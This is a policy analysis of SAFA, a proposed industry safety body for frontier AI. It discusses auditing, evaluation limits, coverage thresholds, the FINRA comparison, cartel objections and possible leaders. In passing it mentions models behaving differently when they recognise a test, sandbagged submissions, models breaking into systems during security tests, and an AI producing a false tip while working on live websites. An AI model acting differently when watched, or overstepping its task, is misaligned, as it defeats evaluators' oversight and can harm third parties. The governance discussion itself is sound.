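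金融界 reported that SAFA would set qualifications for auditors of both laboratories and models. The two jobs need different skills. A model auditor must be able to judge whether a hacking test was hard enough, while a laboratory auditor needs to examine access controls, logs and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. SAFA would have to set independence rules for both. It could bar auditors from selling consultancy to the companies they audit, limit how much of their income comes from one client, and make them wait before taking a job with a client. Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators, so that people don't treat evaluation as a step towards a job at a frontier company.

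Certification alone would not give an auditor access to a company, however, so SAFA's members would have to promise access to any auditor it had certified. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting access and funding in the same multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The agreements would also cover models that a company uses internally but has not released.

The harder objection is that the companies being audited would control the body that approves their auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* allows a market in private assurance only if the government approves the assurers and keeps the authority to act when they fail. SAFA has no such government backing. It could publish its criteria and let people from outside the industry decide which auditors to approve, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

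### The measurement problem

All four functions depend on being able to measure how dangerous a model is. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" because benchmarks saturate, nobody reports the uncertainty in results, and a certificate issued at one moment does not stay valid for a system that keeps changing.

A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish between them. A perfect score on a hacking test, for example, shows that a model has the skills tested but not how much more it can do. SAFA could decide in advance when to replace a test, for instance once a leading model exceeds 90%. It would need to run both the old and new tests on the same models for a while so that scores could be compared from year to year. Harder tests also cost more to write, and SAFA would need to reset the pass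 mark for each one.

Some of the uncertainty in test results is easier to deal with. Suppose the rules allow the release of a model that completes fewer than 15% of a certain class of dangerous tasks, and testers see it complete 12 out of 100. The model appears to pass, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 20%, so the test has not shown that the rate is below 15%. If it had completed 120 out of 1,000, the interval would be about 10% to 14%, and the pass would be much more convincing. SAFA could require testers to publish the interval, and pass a model only if the upper end is below the limit. Companies would then have a reason to pay for larger tests, because smaller ones give wider intervals and are harder to pass.

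The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for the possibility that the testers failed to draw out the model's full capabilities, that the tasks were unlike real attacks, or that the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. These uncertainties can't be calculated as a percentage, but testers can report how much effort they made and let a second team try to beat their result. Nguyen and colleagues also want any standards body to state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence, which would make a certificate less useful to companies as advertising.

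To keep certificates from becoming outdated, they recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a single model's score on a single date. This suits products that change every few weeks, but a company can follow a sound process and still release a dangerous model. SAFA would do better to certify the process and also require tests of each model, with results that expire. It could require a new test whenever the developer trained the model further, gave it new tools or weakened a safeguard.

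Even that list of triggers would have missed the Philadelphia case. Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, nine months before the false tip, and there is no sign that a change to the model caused the tip. The company was using the model internally for an unusual exercise on live websites, which release tests would probably not have covered. To catch such a case, a certificate would have to lapse for new uses as well as new versions, including uses inside the company that built the model.

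## Which companies and models would it cover?

SAFA would reportedly decide for itself which models count as frontier models, but no definition is public yet. The definition matters because common tests can classify the same model differently, and because it would determine which companies pay for SAFA's checks. Some competitors already fear that three rich companies will write rules for everyone else.

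### Four ways to draw the line

Laws mostly decide which models to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, and they can train a small model on a large one's answers with little compute. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models.

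Benchmark scores, which Hassabis preferred, measure what a model can do. But someone has to run the benchmarks on a model to find out whether the rules require further testing. A developer could also avoid the rules by keeping its model's score down, for instance by submitting a weakened version.

A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects startups. California, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are, because a well-funded lab can have a very strong model before it has many customers, and a company that gives its model away may never earn much from it.

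SAFA could also test models directly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. This option fits SAFA's purpose most closely, but it is also the most expensive. Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody yet has a settled way to assess frontier models, which is a bigger problem for this option than for the others.

If SAFA sets the line at a fixed score, ordinary models will cross it as they improve, and SAFA could end up supervising startups and universities. A line that moves with the best models, say within ten points of the top score, would keep the list short. But older models would drop off the list as better ones came out, even though they would be just as capable of helping someone make a pathogen, for example, as when SAFA first tested them.

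### One model, five answers

As an invented example, an open-weight model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developer earns $200 million a year and trains it on 20 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The last two lines in the table are also invented.

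| Definition | Line | This model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, EU | 10²⁵ operations | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Inside |
| Compute, California | 10²⁶ operations | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Outside |
| Revenue, California's heaviest duties | $500 million | $200 million | Outside |
| Benchmark | 70% on a hard programming test | 74% | Inside |
| Dangerous ability | 15% of a set of hacking tasks | 9% | Outside |

The developer could truthfully tell California that it has no frontier model and tell its customers that it has one.

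The last result might not hold for long, because anyone can download this model and train it further. A group that trained it on hacking might raise its success rate from 9% to 20%, which would put it over the threshold months after release, without any action by the original developer. A useful test of an open-weight model would have to include this kind of extra training.

SAFA will probably need more than one threshold. It could use compute or an inexpensive benchmark to identify models worth a closer look, then use tests for dangerous abilities to decide what their developers have to do. Revenue is a reasonable basis for deciding who pays.

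Deciding coverage model by model would still leave a gap in coverage, because a strict benchmark could easily exempt Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model behind the false tip in Philadelphia. Rules on incident reports would work better if they covered every model a frontier company runs.

### What is known about SAFA's scope

李's summary of The Information's report is still the fullest account of the plan's scope. 李 links the expected absence of Meta and many open-weight developers from the first evaluations to the vague definition of a frontier model, which suggests the planners don't currently consider those developers' models to be frontier models.

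For Meta this is debatable. One of its models broke into a real company's systems during a security test this year, as did models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It would be hard to write a definition based on hacking ability that includes those two companies but leaves out Meta, though one based on general benchmark scores might. Politics may also have played a part, since Mark Zuckerberg opposed the federally supervised version of the body and a voluntary organisation cannot evaluate an unreleased model without its owner's consent.

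The summary doesn't make clear whether companies without a frontier model could join, or whether companies with one could stay out. Letting in companies without one would give smaller developers a say in rules that might later apply to them. If frontier developers could stay out, SAFA would have a standard for companies that never agreed to it. According to 李, the membership terms are undecided, and some people worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for open-weight developers to help set standards.

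### Where the other developers stand

No report places Microsoft in SAFA's working group, but it looks like the most natural fourth member. It founded the Frontier Model Forum with the three companies, and Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal in July. Microsoft has also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles for responsible AI development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also signed, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December).

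Amazon has no known position on SAFA, but as a large investor in Anthropic it has a stake in the outcome whether or not it joins. In mid-2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed Amazon and Meta alongside the Forum's four founders. The Forum asks its members for evidence that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Meta has therefore already presented itself to the Forum as a frontier company, so it would be awkward for Meta to tell SAFA that it isn't one.

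xAI, the developer that Elon Musk founded, was not on that list. Musk's own position on the body has shifted, so his company is hard to count on.

Musk and Zuckerberg attended the White House lunch on 29 September, along with Nadella, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The resulting pledge covers more companies than the group planning SAFA, but commits them to less. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes it as encouraging companies to hire an outside auditor, whose reports would go to a committee that Zuckerberg identified as each company's own board. No public authority would receive the reports. Görgen also notes that nobody has said whether the pledge will absorb SAFA or exist beside it. If asked to join SAFA, Meta and xAI could now reply that they have already made a safety promise to the president.

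Other companies may prefer different rules. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, proposed its own guidelines in August under the similar name SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

No report mentions SAFA inviting a Chinese developer or a Chinese developer asking to join. SAFA would have little hold over Chinese developers unless it could shut them out of the US market. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would also have good reason to refuse to hand unreleased models to an organisation that their American competitors set up. Nguyen and colleagues expect even friendly governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

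### The "cartel" charge

Aidan Gomez made the best-known case against letting the leading companies write the rules in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay of 13 September. It appeared one day after Amodei's call for a slowdown and two days before OpenAI confirmed the work on a standards body, so Gomez was attacking the general idea without knowing SAFA's details. He accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but questions "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". He thinks a few dominant companies are using fear to win an exception from competition rules, and calls the result a cartel. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made a similar comparison that month in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

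Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. It recognised three rating agencies and, Gomez writes, never published criteria for how another firm could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still three. Gomez leaves out that the SEC recognised several more in between, but mergers left the market as closed as before. The agencies also took payment from the companies whose bonds they graded, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

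His second example is the exemption from competition law that car manufacturers won in Europe in 1985. They had argued that modern cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them. The European Commission rewrote the exemption in 2002, partly to give independent garages better access to technical information. The safety argument was partly true, but the manufacturers also profited from it.

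The rating agencies owed their position to a government rule, and SAFA would start without one. Its certificate would become a barrier only if others began to require it, which could happen without a new law. A bank might refuse to buy a model that SAFA had not certified, or an insurer might charge more to cover one. Cohere sells to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, which would probably be among the first customers to ask for a certificate. Exempting small developers would then be of limited help, because they would have no certificate to show. SAFA could offer a cheaper, optional certificate for models below the threshold.

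Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer. Cohere competes with all three founders, and it published the weights of its Command A+ model for anyone to use and modify (BetaKit, *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*). It is also much smaller. Fortune (2026) put Cohere's value after its merger with the German company Aleph Alpha at around $20 billion, while Anthropic's last valuation in the summer was $965 billion. But the founders also have a commercial interest, and they control the definition.

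Giving open-source developers a seat on the board, as Hassabis proposed, would be a partial answer. One or two members can't outvote the founders, but they would see drafts early and could object in public before a rule took effect. Published criteria for joining would probably help more, since Gomez criticizes the SEC for lacking them.

### What compliance could cost

Much of the cost of following a safety standard is about the same for a small company as for a large one, since both need secure test environments, people who can run the tests and an auditor. The table below illustrates the effect with invented figures. It assumes that each covered developer spends $20 million a year on compliance, with $12 million going to outside tests and audits and $8 million to its own staff and facilities.

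| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost if each pays its own way | Cost with a shared levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, closed models | $20 billion | $20 million (0.1% of revenue) | $48 million (0.24%) |
| Medium-sized | $200 million | $20 million (10%) | $8.4 million (4.2%) |
| Small, open-weight | $20 million | $20 million (100%) | $8.04 million (40%) |

If each developer covers its own costs, a large company will barely notice the expense, a medium-sized one may lose its profit, and a small one cannot operate. Open-weight developers are more likely to be among the smaller companies, because people can use their models without paying them.

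The last column shows what happens if SAFA funds all the outside tests and audits with a 0.2% levy on each developer's revenue. The levy would raise about $40 million, enough to cover the $36 million bill. The two smaller developers' costs would fall by more than half, though they would still pay for their own staff. The large developer's costs would more than double, because it would be subsidising its competitors. The founders' response to a proposal like this will be a fair test of Gomez's suspicion.

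The usual reply is that small developers would be exempt because they don't build frontier models. That is a good answer for most startups today. The three founders would also reportedly bear most of the costs in the first round, which a cartel would be unlikely to do. But the exemption argument weakens as training becomes cheaper and small companies reach the frontier threshold on modest budgets. They would then have to follow standards the founders had already written around much larger organisations.

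### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers would be unable to follow some rules. Anthropic found its hacking incidents by searching its records of what its models had done. When other people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer has no such records and can't switch the model off after an accident. A standard that required developers to keep these records and be able to switch models off would effectively ban publishing weights, even if nobody intended that.

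SAFA's founders do not seem to agree about open weights. According to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter this summer supporting open-weight models. Anthropic was the one major company that had not signed, although Amodei accepted that such models widen access and strengthen competition. This makes a joint plan to shut out open developers less likely, but it also means the three companies may struggle to agree on a rule.

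Leaving out open-weight models would be the easy compromise, but probably a mistake. Someone who wants to misuse a model will choose one without effective safeguards, and an open-weight model's safeguards are often easy to remove. If SAFA checked only closed models, it would add cost and delay to the products that are easiest to monitor and ignore capable models that nobody can recall once they are released. Its members would also lose sales to companies that skipped the checks, and would soon want weaker rules for themselves.

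A better standard would assign each duty to whoever can carry it out. Publication is irreversible, so the developer would test the model beforehand, with its safeguards removed and after some extra training in dangerous skills. Cloud companies that run the model for customers would keep the records and report incidents. The standard still couldn't be applied to people who run the model privately.

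SAFA could also test open-weight models whose developers refuse to join, including Chinese ones, because it could download them without anyone's permission. It could publish the results for the companies and agencies that have to defend against misuse. But it could start testing a model only after its release, when anyone could already have a copy.

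## How does FINRA work, and how much of it would SAFA copy?

FINRA can make brokerage firms obey its rules because federal law requires most of them to join. The SEC approves the rules and can overturn FINRA's penalties. SAFA would copy FINRA's structure as a private, industry-run organisation, but there are no reports of a law that would require companies to join or an agency that would check its work.

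### From a voluntary association to a compulsory one

When Congress created the SEC in 1934, it left the stock exchanges to police their own members under the new agency's supervision. But many brokers traded outside any exchange, and nobody policed them in the same way. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these brokers form private associations, which had to register with the SEC and discipline their members. In 1939 the brokers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

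Joining was voluntary at first, but the Act let the NASD forbid its members to offer outsiders the favourable prices that brokers gave one another, so a broker who stayed out had to trade on the same terms as the general public. Congress made membership compulsory for most firms in 1983. Today the Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to them. The main exception is for firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to.

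FINRA was formed in 2007, when the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokers. Before the merger, firms that belonged to both faced two rulebooks and two sets of examiners.

The NASD grew from a voluntary association into a regulator that brokers cannot avoid, which could encourage SAFA's founders. But the NASD answered to the SEC from the beginning, and a statute allowed its members to treat outsiders worse than fellow members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no such permission if they agreed to do the same.

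### How big is FINRA?

FINRA had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, according to its June industry snapshot (FINRA, 2026). These firms had 639,723 registered representatives, the people licensed to do securities business with the public. Most firms are small, and 2,832 have 150 representatives or fewer. The 155 largest account for about 83% of all representatives.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) sets operating expenses at $1.22 billion and expected revenue at $1.62 billion. It budgets for 3,812 staff, down from 4,382 in 2025, after a reorganisation in which FINRA paid some employees to leave. That is still more than one employee for each firm FINRA regulates.

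Fines made up less than 5% of FINRA's operating revenue in 2025, at $74.2 million, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. FINRA budgets for no income from fines and does not base pay on them, so its staff have less reason to fine firms to cover their own salaries.

A single case, against Robinhood Securities, accounted for about a third of the 2025 total. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reported that the firm paid $26 million and that, without that case, the total would have fallen by 15% from 2024. Brian Rubin, a lawyer who tracks these cases, attributed the decline partly to a rising stock market and a shrinking number of brokers. He also said FINRA had been settling more problems with firms informally.

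FINRA expels only about one firm in a thousand each year. Its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) records one expelled firm and four suspended ones, along with 187 people barred from the industry and 235 suspended. FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 19 expulsions over the previous five years, with a peak of seven in 2022. The threat of expulsion still works, because an expelled firm loses its right to do business with the public.

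### One rule, from proposal to expulsion

FINRA's Rule 2122 requires brokers' fees for their services to be reasonable and forbids unfair discrimination between customers. If FINRA wanted to tighten the rule, its staff would draft the change, usually after consulting committees of member firms, and its board would approve the draft. FINRA would then file it with the SEC, which would publish it for public comment.

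Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC has 45 days from publication, or 90 if it needs longer, to approve the rule, reject it or open a fuller review. It must finish a fuller review within 240 days. It can approve only a rule that is consistent with the Act, which among other things forbids unnecessary burdens on competition. The SEC would therefore have to answer Aidan Gomez's complaint about AI companies writing rules for their rivals.

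Minor rule changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite or delete any FINRA rule on its own initiative.

Once a rule is in force, FINRA's examiners check whether firms follow it. In 2025 they did 970 routine examinations, enough to cover a little under a third of the members, and chose firms based on risk. They also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a particular concern. Members must hand over records and answer questions, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry for that reason alone.

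Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, went through nearly every later stage. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* gives the chronology. In 2019 FINRA filed a complaint accusing Alpine of charging unreasonable and discriminatory fees, making unauthorised trades and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a FINRA hearing panel ruled against the firm and ordered it to pay customers more than $2.3 million in restitution, stop the violations and leave the industry permanently.

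Alpine appealed to FINRA's internal appeals body, the National Adjudicatory Council. In April 2023, while the appeal was pending, FINRA opened a second, faster case. It had concluded that Alpine had committed more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop, by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. The council later upheld part of the original decision and expelled the firm.

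A firm that loses before the council can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. This gives the accused several chances to correct a mistake, but it can take far longer than the useful life of an AI model. In a separate case against Frank Black and his firm Southeast Investments, the SEC took 11 years to reduce the penalty to $73,500 and lift a lifetime ban, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing*. (The foundation represents Black.)

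### What the courts require

Besides disputing the penalties, Alpine sued FINRA in federal court in October 2022, arguing that the whole arrangement was unconstitutional. One of its arguments relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give government power to a private organisation unless a government agency supervises it and has the final say.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine through the faster procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business almost at once, so a later reversal by the SEC would have come too late. The court did not declare FINRA unconstitutional, and it let the disciplinary case continue.

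On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. The law firm Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that this left FINRA's structure intact but open to future challenges. FINRA filed a rule change with the SEC the same day, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2025). An expulsion now can't take effect until the firm's 30-day appeal period ends or the SEC completes its review. Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial* notes that the delay appears to protect only firms, so a ban on an individual could still take effect before the SEC reviews it.

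The wider constitutional claims went back to a lower court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the lawsuit on 23 April 2026. She found that FINRA was a private body subordinate to the SEC. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that she repeatedly cited the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules and reverse its decisions. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer whose firm has represented brokers in other challenges, replied that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on evidence that FINRA gathered under its own procedures. His criticism has some force, since an overseer that sees only the regulator's evidence will miss whatever the regulator left out.

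Howell did not decide whether a firm facing FINRA penalties has a right to a jury, because that claim belonged in a federal appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). In June another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled against a firm owner who claimed that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. But the court also raised doubts about the lack of a jury, as InvestmentNews reported in *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

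Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal. Black's case is heading to the Fourth Circuit after a trial judge criticised FINRA's structure but dismissed the suit because the SEC had already finished with the case. InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution* (2026) reported that two more brokers sued in April. A new regulator built on FINRA's model would probably face similar lawsuits from its first serious penalty onwards.

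SAFA could still operate as a voluntary club under these rulings. A private association with no public power can usually expel a member under its own rules without asking a government agency first. The rulings would matter if Congress made SAFA's approval a condition of selling a frontier model, as Hassabis wanted for his own proposed body. A government agency would then need the power to review SAFA's rules and decisions, and probably to block a company's exclusion from the market before it took effect.

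That last requirement fits AI badly. A broker that keeps overcharging customers during an appeal can repay them if it loses, but waiting months for a review could be disastrous if a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Courts might accept a faster procedure for suspending one model, since a suspension is less final than closing a company. It would be safer for the supervising agency to issue emergency orders itself, on SAFA's advice.

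### FINRA and SAFA compared

The right-hand column describes SAFA based on press reports through early December 2026. Where an entry is "not reported", the founders may have a plan that isn't public.

| | FINRA | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities Exchange Act, as amended by the Maloney Act; registered with the SEC | No statute; legal form not reported |
| Compulsory membership | Yes, for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | No power to compel; membership terms undecided |
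| Government supervisor | SEC, with oversight by Congress | None |
| Rule approval | SEC approves most rules after public comment | No outside approval or public comment reported |
| Inspection rights | Members must provide records and testimony | Not reported; auditors would need the companies' consent |
| Sanctions | Fines, restitution, suspension, expulsion, bans on individuals | Not set out |
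| Funding | Mostly fees from members, with new fees filed with the SEC | Details not settled publicly; presumably the companies |
| Appeals | Internal council, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not reported |

FINRA's rules are binding mainly because membership is compulsory. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer trade for the public. If SAFA expelled OpenAI, the company could keep selling its models and would lose only the advantages that customers, insurers or officials gave to SAFA members.

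FINRA needs evidence before it can punish anyone, and its examiners can inspect firms without negotiating access with each one. SAFA's certified auditors could examine only companies that had agreed to let them in.

SAFA could get some of these powers by contract. Its members could promise to open their records, pay fines and accept an arbitrator's decision, and a court could enforce those promises. But a member that disliked a decision could leave as soon as the contract allowed. Leaving FINRA is much harder, because a broker that resigns has to give up its public business, and FINRA can still bring a case against it for two years afterwards.

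Government supervision of FINRA mainly protects people from FINRA itself. The SEC can reject a rule that favours large firms or reverse an unfair penalty, and the public can read a proposal before it takes effect. A company that SAFA treated unfairly would have only the protections that SAFA's founders chose to write into its rules.

Supervision also makes the penalties more credible. The SEC may also pursue a member that breaks FINRA's rules. In 2025, FINRA referred 1,729 matters to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. SAFA could report a suspected crime to the police, as anyone can, but many breaches of its standards would not be illegal.

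The parts of FINRA that SAFA would copy are still useful. FINRA's members help write its rules, so their expertise reaches the rulebook without Congress having to pass a law. FINRA also ran more than 322,000 qualification exams in 2025, and SAFA's certificates for auditors would serve a similar purpose on a tiny scale. Neither writing rules nor running exams would by itself have stopped Alpine from overcharging its customers.

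### A supervised regulator for AI companies

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed applying FINRA's whole structure to AI companies, including the parts that SAFA lacks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published the article by Harvard Law School student Mark Thomas on 29 April, eleven weeks before Hassabis published his essay.

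Under his plan, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation. The thresholds could combine computing power, revenue and research spending. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that organisation, and the Forum would write rules on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and autonomous AI behaviour. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, which should satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine.

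Thomas illustrates the plan with a model that scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to fix the problem or hold the model back. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the Forum failed to act, the agency could sue to suspend the model.

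Thomas's main reason is competition. A company that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and may lose customers and then investors. He cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee for new models, which the company explained partly by the speed of its rivals. If every company had to run the same tests, being careful would not put any of them at a disadvantage. A voluntary body can hold companies to the same tests only if they join, and only for as long as they stay.

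Thomas also argues that the companies know much more than any government about how their models work. An industry-funded body could hire people with that knowledge at market wages and borrow safety staff from the companies. It could also use FINRA's fast procedure to update its tests much sooner than Congress could amend a law. He wants checks before release because lawsuits could only follow the harm, and nobody can undo a catastrophe or pay for the damage.

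The companies could end up controlling their own regulator. Thomas accepts this risk but points out that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and a formal process would make their influence easier to see. This is a good answer for a body that has to publish its drafts and defend them to an agency, but a weak one for SAFA, which has no known duty to do either.

FINRA's past partly supports the worry. In the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, which the NASD then ran, avoided quoting many prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at customers' expense. Researchers exposed the pattern in 1994, and the SEC then demanded more public representation on the governing board. Thomas treats the scandal as a lesson for the designers of a new body. But it also shows that an industry regulator can overlook a practice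 that benefits most of its members, even when a federal agency supervises it.

Thomas is less worried about rules that keep out new competitors. Frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so he doesn't think the cost of compliance would make much difference. His argument is convincing for another company of OpenAI's size, but less so for a smaller developer that reaches the threshold cheaply. FINRA's membership fell by 29% between 2011 and 2025, while the number of registered representatives rose by 2%. Small AI developers therefore have reason to ask whether FINRA's rules drove small firms out, though mergers and changes in the brokerage business may explain much of the decline.

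Thomas called his proposal the most politically viable path to regulation because it offers something to both sides. People worried about safety would get enforceable rules, and companies would help write them and could get one national standard instead of different state laws. The White House's stalled draft order is evidence against this claim, since an order should have been easier to get than the law Thomas wants. But a president acting alone would probably have struggled to make membership compulsory.

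He acknowledged in *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a post introducing the article to an AI risk forum, that many details of adaptation and governance were still unspecified.

### Where finance is a poor guide

FINRA regulates thousands of firms, while Thomas expects an AI version to have perhaps a dozen members. He thinks a supervisor could watch so few companies closely, and a fraudster could not hide among them as Bernie Madoff did among the brokers. But the small number would also make discipline harder. FINRA can expel one broker without much effect on the market, and the firm's customers can move to another. Barring Google or OpenAI would disrupt millions of users and perhaps parts of the government, so the threat would be hard to believe. Smaller penalties, such as suspending a single model or one of its features, would be more credible.

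SAFA would also find it harder to recruit impartial judges. People from member firms can sit on FINRA's disciplinary panels, and with 3,184 firms, FINRA can usually find someone who has no stake in the result. If SAFA accused one of its three founders, every judge from the other two would work for a direct competitor. SAFA would have to use retired engineers, academics or professional arbitrators instead.

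The greatest difference is in what each body can measure. FINRA processes an average of 885 billion market events a day, such as orders and trades, and brokers keep records of what they charge. With this data, FINRA could count Alpine's violations and put a dollar figure on them. The size of a fee is on record, even if people dispute whether it was reasonable. Test results for a frontier model depend heavily on the testers' effort, so a penalty based on them would be much easier to challenge.

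SAFA could avoid part of this difficulty by starting with rules about conduct. It could check records to see whether a company isolated a test from the internet, reported an incident within the deadline or gave auditors the right version of a model, much as FINRA can check records of trades. FINRA spends much of its effort on such rules, including those on supervision and record-keeping. SAFA could add penalties for exceeding a danger threshold once testers agree on how to measure one.

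SAFA would also face a kind of secrecy problem that FINRA never has. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. A SAFA examiner might discover a new way to attack a power grid. Handling that finding too openly could help an attacker, but if intelligence agencies took control of such findings, the public might come to see SAFA as their subsidiary.

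## Who would run SAFA, and who would pay for it?

The three companies have reportedly discussed at least six people for SAFA's leading posts, but nobody has announced an appointment. SAFA has no published budget or board rules, and these will probably affect its independence more than the choice of chief executive.

### The people under discussion

李 named Sriram Krishnan, Arati Prabhakar, Condoleezza Rice and David Friedberg as candidates for the leading posts, but did not say which post each might fill. 李 also named Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers.

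Some names are better supported than others. The Information's public topic tags include Krishnan, Prabhakar, Rice and Christiano, but not Friedberg or Barnes. The evidence for those two is 李's summary, though the tag list may not be complete. The reported approach to Krishnan about the chief executive's job is also weakly supported, because 金融界's version carries a notice that AI generated the text from third-party data.

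The group had not formally approached some of the six, so being on the list doesn't show that a person wants the job. None was known to have accepted or refused by 5 December, and none is known to have commented publicly on SAFA.

Krishnan was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and then, from January 2025 to June 2026, a senior White House adviser on AI. During that time the administration published an AI plan that favoured light regulation and encouraged open-weight models. He knows the officials whose cooperation SAFA would need, and he left before Hassabis's proposal divided them. But Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so SAFA would need to know whether he still has a stake in the firm's funds.

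Prabhakar ran the White House science office under President Biden. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, she had earlier worked at the defence research agency DARPA, the venture capital firm US Venture Partners and NIST, the agency that now houses CAISI. She was in the White House in 2023 when it obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, and SAFA would have to turn commitments of that kind into specific practices. Her experience fits the work better than Krishnan's, though she would probably have less influence with the current administration.

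Rice was secretary of state under George W. Bush and directs the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. She could help SAFA win over foreign governments, but she would depend on others for technical judgement. Friedberg is an entrepreneur and investor who worked at Google early in his career. He has co-hosted a podcast with David Sacks, who opposed the federally supervised regulator.

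Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded the evaluation non-profit METR. She has more direct experience in SAFA's field than any of the four candidates for the other posts. METR might apply for SAFA's certification, and she would have to stay out of that decision.

### Christiano's conflict of interest

Christiano also used to work at OpenAI. On 9 September, about two weeks before The Information linked him to SAFA, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the company's board as well, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer there.

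He also joined the Foundation's safety and security committee, which has the final say over releases of OpenAI's models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. He could help design a test as SAFA's scientific adviser and then, as a committee member, help decide whether OpenAI should release a model that had failed it.

Nothing in Christiano's record suggests that he would go easy on OpenAI. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on aligning AI systems with human interests. He has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI in the near future, and according to Jordan News, he thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Google and Anthropic would still be right to hesitate before showing confidential test results to a director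 of OpenAI's parent. Christiano could give up the OpenAI seat, or SAFA could limit him to questions of method and keep individual companies' results from him.

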